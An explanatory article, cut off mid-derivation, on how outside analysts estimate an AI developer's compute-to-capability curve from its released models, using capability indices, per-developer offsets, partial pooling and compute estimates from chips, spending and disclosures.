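# Estimating how a rival AI developer turns training compute into capability, using its released models

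## What is a developer's compute-to-capability curve, and why would an outsider fit one?

A compute-to-capability curve is a fitted relation between the amount of computation used to train an AI model and the finished model's performance on tests. An outside analyst can fit one for a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese firm DeepSeek by plotting its released models, using the known or estimated training computation for each, and drawing a line through them. The analyst can then predict how a model from a larger training run by the same company would probably perform, or estimate from a model's performance how much computation it probably took. Neither estimate requires access to the company's offices, staff or data centres, which makes the method appealing when one side of a rivalry or an agreement cannot inspect the other's models directly.

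### Compute, training and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total and not a speed. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The six comes from counting. Running one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much again, so two operations plus four. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Union's guidance: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens.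 Six times 3.8 × 10⁹ times 3.3 × 10¹² is about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure in the guidance. Many recent models are not dense and use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, in which case N stands for that active fraction.

The annex to those guidelines, from the European Commission (2025), also covers a hardware-based approach, which estimates compute from the chips used. PPC Land reports an example in which a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s is estimated to have used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second per chip. Having both approaches is useful because an outsider may know more about the chips than about the model, or vice versa.

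Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Success is measured by pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model attempts tasks, receives a grade for each attempt, and is adjusted towards the attempts that earned good grades. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and pretraining loss does not depend on it.

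Developers keep loss mostly private, but outsiders can measure a model's score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, such as GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) or SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). A single benchmark is of limited use for a long curve, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences on that scale are meaningful. Anthropic has built its own version, the AECI, largely from internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public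 ones.

### The line and its parts

A developer's models fall roughly along a rising straight line when their capability scores are plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each gridline marks ten times the compute of the one before. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more compute than the last.

The idea comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which found that prediction error fell as a smooth power law in compute. Benchmark performance need not follow the same pattern. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected benchmark results for 77 pretrained models in 21 families. A family is a set of models in different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.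 They reduced the benchmark results to a few underlying components, and the first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Among models whose training compute they could find, that component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, and the line accounted for over 90% of the variation. This fit is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because a family often has only three to five members and any steadily rising set of four points lies close to some line.

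*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) arguably offers better evidence. It built the scale behind the ECI from 179 models and 38 benchmarks without using any information about compute, and the resulting scores still appeared to grow linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the statistical model behind such an index determines the spacing of its points, so the straight line is partly a product of the scale. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes this criticism and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This hardly matters for forecasting a score on the same scale, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what ten more points would let a model do.

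The line is not the same for everyone. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an equation to 809 models that separates the ingredients. Leaving out a term for the model's release period, it has the form

score = constant + slope × log₁₀(C) + developer offset + residual

The slope is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in training compute. The developer offset is how far one developer's line lies above or below the average line for the field. The residual is how far a single model lies above or below its own developer's line.

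In an invented example, the field's line passes through 130 points at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer whose line is parallel but passes through 134 at 10²⁵ FLOP has an offset of +4, which is the vertical gap between the two lines on the plot. If one of its models was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 136, that model has a residual of +2, which is the vertical gap between the model's dot and the developer's line.

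Analysts also state an offset as a multiple of compute, meaning how many times more compute an average developer would need to reach the same score. The multiple is ten raised to the power of offset divided by slope, here 10^(4/10), or about 2.5. Multiplying a model's training compute by this factor gives its effective compute, so a model this developer trains with 10²⁵ FLOP is about as capable as one an average developer trains with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues did the same calculation with real data. They scored models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, converted the scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), and found a slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. DeepSeek's offset was 0.28, which gives a factor of 2.3 relative to their baseline, a group of small developers rather than the field's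 average.

Models trained with equal compute can differ in capability partly because of their dates. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, points out that newer models outperform older ones that took the same compute. Much of the remaining difference seems to come from the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, crossed the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years and trained the combinations. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for the same result 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The experiment was small, at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, about a millionth of a large modern run, so the exact ratio may not hold at full size. An advantage in data would give a developer a lasting offset, because companies guard their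 methods for collecting and filtering text and reuse them from one model to the next.

### Who would fit one, and for what

The most obvious user of such a curve is a party to an agreement that limits training runs or requires developers to declare them, meaning to report their compute to others. The EU already has a similar requirement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that a developer should estimate training compute before pretraining begins and notify the EU's AI Office of any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold beyond which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The notification gives the amount of compute, but the regulator is worried about what the model will be able to do, so someone has to estimate capability from compute.

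How compute converts into capability is now disputed. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, and backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If strong models need less compute than people thought, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which is a question about the height and slope of the compute-to-capability curve.

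A government assessing a foreign developer has the same problem with less help. It may have intelligence about chip purchases or the size of a data centre, and it can usually test whatever the developer releases, but it will receive no notification. Even domestic developers are hard to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed common limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. But both companies disclosed these voluntarily, and Pachocki admits that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A more secretive rival could give that disadvantage more weight and publish nothing.

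Safety institutes and independent evaluators have a milder interest, mainly in knowing which dangers to prepare tests for. For example, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compared six ways of forecasting benchmark scores, some based on compute and others on release date, and checked them against 38 models whose scores were already known. It went on to use a method based on release date. A forecast by date is useful to an institute that wants to know what is coming next year, but not to an inspector who has a declaration for one particular run.

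These customers use the curve in two different ways, and errors affect each use differently. In the earlier example, the invented developer scores 134 points at 10²⁵ FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The forward use predicts a score from compute, so if the developer declares a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the analyst forecasts a score of about 149. An error in the declared figure changes this forecast only modestly. If the true figure were twice as large, the forecast would be 3 points too low.

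The curve can also be used backward, to estimate training compute from a capability score. If a model that nobody declared scores 141, for example, the analyst finds that score on the developer's line and reads off about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of 3 points in the score changes this estimate by a factor of two. The analyst must also know who trained the model, because each developer has its own line, and must assume that the developer worked in its usual way. A developer that had found a better method would look as though it had used more compute than it did. So would one that used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI, in an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, observes that official compute counts typically leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

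Once a declared model comes out, an outsider can combine the two uses as a check. A score far above the forecast suggests that the developer under-reported its compute or became more efficient, but an outsider cannot tell which from the curve alone.

### Why one developer at a time

An analyst who uses the field's average line, which is based on hundreds of models, can misjudge a developer whose efficiency differs from the average. In the invented example, the undeclared model's 141 points imply 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the average line but 5 × 10²⁵ on the developer's own line. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the analyst would wrongly suspect a breach. For a less efficient developer, the average line would underestimate compute, and the analyst could miss a real breach.

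Some evidence also suggests that the average line hides changes at individual companies. In late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) looked at each company's best ECI scores over time in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts opened in 2024. The rate of improvement at the frontier had roughly doubled in 2024, but on this reading the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not accelerate until late 2025, when it had a similar doubling. Anyone applying the industry's trend to Anthropic in early 2025 would have expected a speed-up that had not yet happened. These trends are over time rather than compute, and nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy, so they support the case for separate curves without proving it.

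But a single developer supplies few calibration points, which are released models whose compute and capability are both known well enough to enter the fit. Ruan and colleagues designed their method around this shortage. Ho and colleagues wanted to estimate slopes from model families that each shared a single training recipe, but found enough data for only three, all from Meta, which publishes its models openly. The developers that most interest a rival are likely to be among the worst documented, as Denain's trends leave out many of the top-performing models because they lack compute estimates. A line fitted to four uncertain points may well forecast worse than the average trend across developers, even if the developer's true trend differs from that average.

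The curve may also shift over time. Drift is the change in a developer's offset from one generation of models to the next, and a curve fitted to old models misses it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the 13 models in OpenAI's disclosure and found loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. Their chart plots loss by date, so some of the fall may come from larger training runs, which would leave the curve unchanged, and only the part due to better methods is drift.

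RL post-training makes total training compute harder to use as the horizontal axis. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and one total described a model fairly well. RL post-training then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1, which Epoch believes to be the same model with reasoning training added, scored 77% when allowed to think for longer. The added training probably used less than a tenth of the original compute. On the invented line above, a tenth more compute adds less than half a point. RL compute evidently did not have the same effect as an equal amount of pretraining compute, so a curve that adds the two together may be measuring the wrong thing.

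Calibration lag is the time or capability gap between the newest calibration point and the developer's best existing model. Developers finish models well before they release them, and some they never release. The OpenAI chart that Cotra and colleagues reproduce includes one such internal model, which they left out of their trend. OpenAI chose to include that model, but an outsider working only from released models could not have plotted it.

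## How is the curve fitted from a handful of released models?

An analyst first combines each model's benchmark results into a single capability score, then fits a line relating the scores to the logarithm of training compute. Both steps use standard statistics. The line fit is unreliable with only three or four calibration points, and much of what researchers have added to the method since 2024 uses other developers' models to improve it.

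### From benchmark results to one score

Ruan and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the origin of the method, built their scale with principal component analysis, a common way of summarising a table with many columns. Their table had a row for each of the 77 pretrained models and a column for each of eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic word problems, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the columns,

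S = γ₁B₁ + γ₂B₂ + … + γ₈B₈

where B₁ to B₈ are a model's benchmark results and γ₁ to γ₈ are the weights. The weights are the ones that spread the models out as widely as possible, given that their squares must add up to one. Each further component does the same for whatever variation the earlier ones leave over.

Three components captured about 97% of the variation in the table. The first gave weight to every benchmark, and Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. The other two emphasized reasoning and programming. An analyst who wants one curve per developer keeps only the first component and so loses about a fifth of the variation.

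This works well when nearly every model has a score on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their results, but scores for frontier models are much patchier. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, which leaves about four-fifths of their table of models and benchmarks empty. Filling in that many blanks before a principal component analysis would make the result largely guesswork.

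They instead estimated the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, with an equation similar to those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = logistic(a_b × (S_m − D_b))

S_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

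This method puts models on one scale even when they have not taken the same tests. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has unknown difficulty, and a_b is 1 for both. Model A scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1, because logistic(1) is 0.73. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 1. Model B has never taken the easy benchmark but scores 73% on the hard one, so its capability is 2. The analyst can now compare the two models and predict that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

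In the real fit, a computer searches for all the capabilities, difficulties and steepness values at once. It picks the ones that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, measured by squared error, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and reduce the steepness values to match. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The ECI is built the same way, with the numbers rescaled, and Epoch AI's documentation lists 41 component benchmarks.

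An ECI score is easier to understand when converted back into benchmark results. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a competition for strong school mathematicians and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

Epoch AI estimates all the scores in the index jointly, so a model's score can shift when new results for other models come in, even if nobody has retested that model. An analyst should therefore refit a developer's curve from the updated scores instead of adding a new model's score to an old list. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

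A single score also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, though some of that is automatic because the index includes them. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer's offset therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks, and adding more image tests to the index would probably lower Anthropic's offset and raise Google's, even if the models stayed the same.

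### A line for each family

Ruan and colleagues related capability to compute with the equation

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

which they treated as an approximation. C is training compute and f labels the model family. θ_f is the slope and ν_f is the intercept, so each family has a line with its own steepness and its own height. Taken literally, ν_f is the score of a model trained with a single operation, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Nobody is interested in that model, and a slight change in the slope moves its predicted score a long way. It is more practical to measure compute from a point near the data. Replacing log₁₀ C with log₁₀ C − 24, for instance, makes the intercept the score at 10²⁴ FLOP.

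The line fitted closely (R² above 0.9) even within families trained mainly on code or on many languages. Ruan and colleagues also used the equation in reverse to compare models from different families. They took Llama 2 as the reference and calculated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model's capability. This gives a compute-equivalent figure even for a model like GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed its compute.

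The study's best-known successes are weaker support for forecasting from compute than they may appear. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. But those equations predicted performance on difficult tasks from results on ordinary benchmarks, so the model already had to exist. The errors were much larger when they predicted the same tasks directly from training compute, with all the model families together. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Sloth*. An analyst looking at a declared training run has to predict from compute, which is the harder problem, because there is no model to test yet.

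Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, but a developer's releases over three years may come from several recipes. Treating those releases as one family gives the analyst more points to fit and more scatter around the line.

### Why three to five models are not enough

An invented company, Developer R, releases three models at once. Their training compute is 10²⁴, 10²⁴·⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and they score 106, 112.5 and 122. The ordinary least-squares line through these points has a slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in compute and a value of 113.5 at the middle model. It misses the three scores by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 points, for an R² of 0.99, and an analyst could easily take it for an excellent fit.

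The uncertainty in the slope depends on how much models scatter around their developer's true line and on how widely they are spaced in compute:

standard error of slope = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here s is the typical residual, x is a model's log₁₀ C, and x̄ is the average of x over the models. Suppose s is 6 points, based on records from other developers. The three models' values of x are −0.5, 0 and +0.5 from their average, so the sum of squares is 0.5 and the standard error of the slope is 6/0.71, or about 8.5. A fitted slope of 16 is therefore compatible with a true slope of 8 or 24.

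Developer R's three models lie within a point of the line, but this is weak evidence against assuming residuals of 6 points, because a line with a free slope and height can pass close to almost any three steadily rising points. Fitting the line leaves only one independent piece of information for judging the scatter. An analyst who estimates s from these three models alone has to allow for this, and the resulting 95% interval for the slope runs from about −6 to 38.

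Adding models helps less than widening the range of compute they cover. Five models spaced evenly over the same tenfold range would reduce the standard error only from 8.5 to 7.6, while three models spread over a hundredfold range would halve it to 4.2. A developer's small, old models are therefore useful for estimating the slope, but they are also the most likely to come from an outdated recipe.

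Errors in the slope and height are also linked, because the fitted line pivots around the middle of the data. An error in the slope doesn't affect the predicted score there, but its effect grows with distance. If the slope is wrong by 8.5 points per order of magnitude, the predicted score is wrong by about 13 points at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is one and a half orders of magnitude above the middle model. Giving the developer's line its own slope also means that its gap from the field's line changes with compute, so no single offset applies everywhere.

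Meta's models show the same instability in real data. Ho and colleagues fitted a slope to each of three LLaMA generations, using four models from each, and got 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. These slopes are in their own capability units per unit of the natural logarithm of compute; multiplying by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The LLaMA 2 slope is two-thirds steeper than the LLaMA 3.1 slope. Meta may have changed something that made extra compute less useful, or the difference may be mostly noise. Ho and colleagues could not explain it, and four models per generation are too few to tell which is true.

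*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025) provides the broadest evidence on how many models a family needs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas gathered data on 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time using a family's smaller models to predict the pretraining loss of its largest. Their rule of thumb is that five models are usually enough, though more are better. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. There is little room to improve on this, because retraining the same model from a different random starting point can change its loss by up to about 3.5%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18%.

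An outsider should probably treat five models as a minimum. Choshen and colleagues had the loss recorded at many points during each training run, and their fits became significantly worse when they used only the end of training. An outsider studying a closed model has only the finished model. Choshen and colleagues also predicted loss, which tends to vary more smoothly with compute than benchmark scores do. However, an outsider fitting a straight line has only two unknowns to estimate, whereas their equation treats parameters and training tokens separately and has five.

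They also found that one odd model can spoil a fit, and that adding a larger model sometimes made the prediction worse. But in 58% of cases, dropping the model that the others predicted badly did more damage to the final prediction than dropping any other. An analyst who deletes a surprising release from a rival's record may well be deleting the most informative point.

The curve is also hard to fit when small models score near zero, because their scores show no trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the accuracy of a family's largest model from its few smallest. The standard fit missed by a median of 21 percentage points. They reduced this to 4.3 by also testing the small models with hints, such as the start of a worked solution, and fitting accuracy jointly against model scale and the amount of help. For one series of models trained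 with steadily increasing compute, they used hints to predict the accuracy of a 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 percentage points from models trained with 10²⁰ FLOP or less.

An outsider who can prompt a rival's models could use the simpler versions of this technique, which require only a written solution to each problem. The technique does not give the analyst more models, though.

### Borrowing from the rest of the field

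When a developer has released only a few models, the analyst can fit that developer alone, which gives the wild slopes described above, or use the field's average line and ignore the developer's identity. Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst estimates one shared slope from many developers but gives each developer its own offset, which is pulled more strongly towards zero when there is less data to support it.

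Maia Polo and colleagues argue that giving every model family its own slope and intercept makes estimation "hard (or impossible)" when a family has few models. In their method, families share the slopes and differ only in an intercept, which they interpret as the family's efficiency at turning training resources into skill. One model is then enough to estimate a new family's intercept. They tested this on 30 families and 12 benchmarks by hiding all but the smallest model of a family and predicting the larger models' scores. Their method matched or beat most of the alternatives. When they revealed a second model, which made it possible to fit a separate slope for that family, the shared-slope method still often did better.

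Their version also treats parameter count and the number of training tokens as separate inputs. Reasoning skill depended mainly on parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore have different expected scores if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more tokens. An outsider who knows only the total compute cannot correct for this, so the difference ends up in the residual.

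*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats each model family's efficiency as a random draw from a normal distribution with an average of zero, which pulls the estimate for a poorly documented family towards the average. The method also gives prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated. Its estimates provably converge on the correct values as the number of families grows, with the number of models in each held fixed. More data from other developers will therefore make the estimate of the shared slope more precise, but the efficiency of a rival with three released models will remain uncertain.

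In the simple case of one capability score, the calculation needs two spreads. Offsets vary between developers by a typical amount τ (a standard deviation), and residuals vary between models of the same developer by s. The raw offset is the average gap between the developer's n models and the field's line. The pooled offset is

pooled offset = w × raw offset, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

The weight w depends on how large the real differences between developers are relative to the noise in an average of n models. If developers differ a lot and the rival has many models, w is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the rival's raw offset. The estimate stays near the field's average when w is small, which happens if developers hardly differ or there is only one noisy model.

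Sharing the slope is reasonable only if slopes are similar. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and measured how far a single slope holds across benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of tuning. On raw benchmark scores, the slope's reliability was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that it varied between these groups by almost as much as its average size. For the general factor underlying the benchmarks, reliability was 0.97. This suggests that a shared slope is more reasonable for a composite index than for a single benchmark. But the study measured scale by parameter count, not compute, and many of the models were modified copies of others, so the result may not fully apply to frontier developers.

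The analyst also has to choose carefully which slope to borrow. Ho and colleagues got an average slope of 0.168 when they fitted the three LLaMA generations separately, but 0.22 when they fitted one line to all the models with known compute. The second figure is probably too high, because recent models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, and fitting a single line attributes the gains from both to compute. Estimating the slope within model families avoids this problem, as does controlling for release date, as Mertens and colleagues at MIT did in their regression.

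### The fit for Developer R

Suppose that the field's line, estimated from many developers, is

S = 100 + 15(log₁₀ C − 24)

so an average developer scores 100 at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Developer R's own slope of 16 is so uncertain that the analyst sets it aside and uses 15. The next step is to compare each model with the field's line.

| log₁₀ C | Field's line | Developer R's score | Gap |
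|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | 100 | 106 | 6 |
| 24.5 | 107.5 | 112.5 | 5 |
| 25.0 | 115 | 122 | 7 |

The raw offset is the average gap, (6 + 5 + 7)/3 = 6 points. Dividing by the slope gives 6/15 = 0.4, and 10⁰·⁴ is about 2.5. On this estimate, an average developer would need about 2.5 times as much compute to match Developer R.

Now suppose that developers typically differ by 6 points (τ = 6), and that models of one developer also typically differ by 6 points (s = 6). With three models, the noise in the average gap has a variance of 6²/3 = 12, against a variance of 6² = 36 between developers. The weight is

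w = 36 / (36 + 12) = 0.75

and the pooled offset is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points. That corresponds to 10^(4.5/15), or about twice the compute. The fitted curve for Developer R is

S = 104.5 + 15(log₁₀ C − 24)

All three of Developer R's models lie above this line, by 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 points. The line is fitted below them because a developer whose first three models beat the field by an average of 6 points has probably been a little lucky as well as good. Among many developers with the same early record, the true offset would average 4.5 points, and their next models would tend to land around that level.

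The pooled offset has a standard error of τ√(1 − w) = 6 × 0.5 = 3 points. One standard error either way gives a range of 1.5 to 7.5 points, or 1.3 to 3.2 times the compute. This range covers only the uncertainty about the offset and treats the field's line, the compute figures and the two spreads as known.

The pooled offset is fairly sensitive to the spreads. If developers typically differed by 3 points instead of 6, the weight would fall to 9/(9 + 12), or 0.43, and the pooled offset to 2.6 points. With the original spreads and a single model 6 points above the line, the weight would be 0.5 and the pooled offset 3 points. With ten models averaging 6 points above the line, the pooled offset would be about 5.5 points.

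The calculation also assumes that the three residuals are independent, which may be wrong. Developer R released the models together, so they probably share training data and methods, and their residuals may be high or low together as a result. Independent residuals with a typical size of 6 points would produce gaps as close together as 5, 6 and 7 only about 3% of the time. In the extreme case, where models released together share their whole residual, three models provide no more information about the developer than one. The weight is then 0.5 and the pooled offset is 3 points, equivalent to 1.6 times the compute. An analyst can judge where the offset lies between 3 and 4.5 points by checking how closely other developers' models cluster when released together. A later release from Developer R would help more than a fourth model from the same batch.

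## How well do outsiders know a rival's compute and capability?

The fit for Developer R treated every compute figure and every score as exact, but for a real developer both are estimates. Even if the developer isn't trying to mislead anyone, errors in those estimates can shift a forecast by more than the 6 points by which Developer R beat the field.

### What developers publish

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores also includes training compute estimates for some models, each with a confidence grade. These six entries show the range.

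| Model | Developer | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | open weights | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | open weights | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed | none | Confident |

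Training compute is easiest to estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The files show how many parameters the model has and how many it uses on each token, and the developer often reports the number of training tokens. Multiplying the parameters used on each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of pretraining compute in FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, matching Epoch AI's figure. If the developer doesn't publish the token count, outsiders have to guess it, because the files don't reveal it. The formula also covers only pretraining, and developers seldom report how much compute reinforcement learning added.

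Some technical papers give chip-hours instead. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 490 trillion operations per second per chip, the rate in the EU's example, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is a third higher, which would require about 650 trillion operations per second per chip. Chip-hours are a good input, but the analyst still has to assume how many operations per second each chip performed.

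Claude Fable 5 has the best grade in the table but no compute figure, so the grade evidently describes the entry as a whole. Epoch AI lists no compute for any of the 2026 Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has an estimate, but none of the models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 does. An analyst who wants a current curve for one of these companies has to estimate the compute some other way.

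### Hardware, spending and prices

One way to estimate a rival's training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run and the speed each chip actually reaches. For example, 25,000 H100s running for 90 days at 400 trillion operations per second would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider may be able to work out the number of chips from the size of a building or its power supply. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, includes an estimate of this kind for Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. But capacity is a speed, so to calculate training compute the outsider also needs to know how long the run lasted and how much of the site it used.

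It can also be hard to tell which developer is using which chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five large American developers uses. This differs from how much they own, because some of them rent most of their compute from cloud companies. National or global chip sales are an even poorer guide to a developer's compute, since Epoch AI judged that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

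A developer's spending sets a very loose upper limit on the compute it could have used for a training run. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At the EU example's chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 57 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the run costs about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that quarter's spending. The quarter's spending would therefore cover almost any training run an outsider might suspect.

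Most of the compute goes elsewhere, including to serving customers and to experiments that test which training recipes work best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes You on how much compute developers put into these experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates compute, as one of three measurements meant to show the public how fast AI development is moving. A breakdown like this lowers the upper limit on what any one run could have used. It doesn't give the size of a particular run, because that depends on how the company divided each category between models. If a tenth of the $10 billion went to pretraining, it would pay for one run of nearly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP or almost nine runs of 10²⁶, and fitting a compute-to-capability curve requires knowing which. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing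 down, so a breakdown from before an agreement may not apply after it.

An analyst can also estimate training compute from prices, though less directly. The analyst starts with what a developer charges per token, subtracts an assumed profit margin to get the cost of running the model, and works out how many active parameters would cost that much on the chips in use. A rule of thumb then gives the number of training tokens a model of that size should have, and the parameters and tokens together give the compute. Every step needs an assumption about something the developer keeps private.

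### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders rarely find out how accurate their estimates of closed models were. Anthropic gave them a partial answer when it disclosed that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. As backslashN noted, an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out that later stage of training doesn't explain why it is low.

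This is an upper limit for an unnamed majority of models. It gives no figure for any single model, so it adds no calibration point to Anthropic's curve. The largest models could also have exceeded it, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did.

Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he revised the guess after the disclosure. His numbers show how an estimate of this kind can go wrong. If a developer trains a model on r tokens for each active parameter, then D = rN and the usual formula becomes

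C ≈ 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

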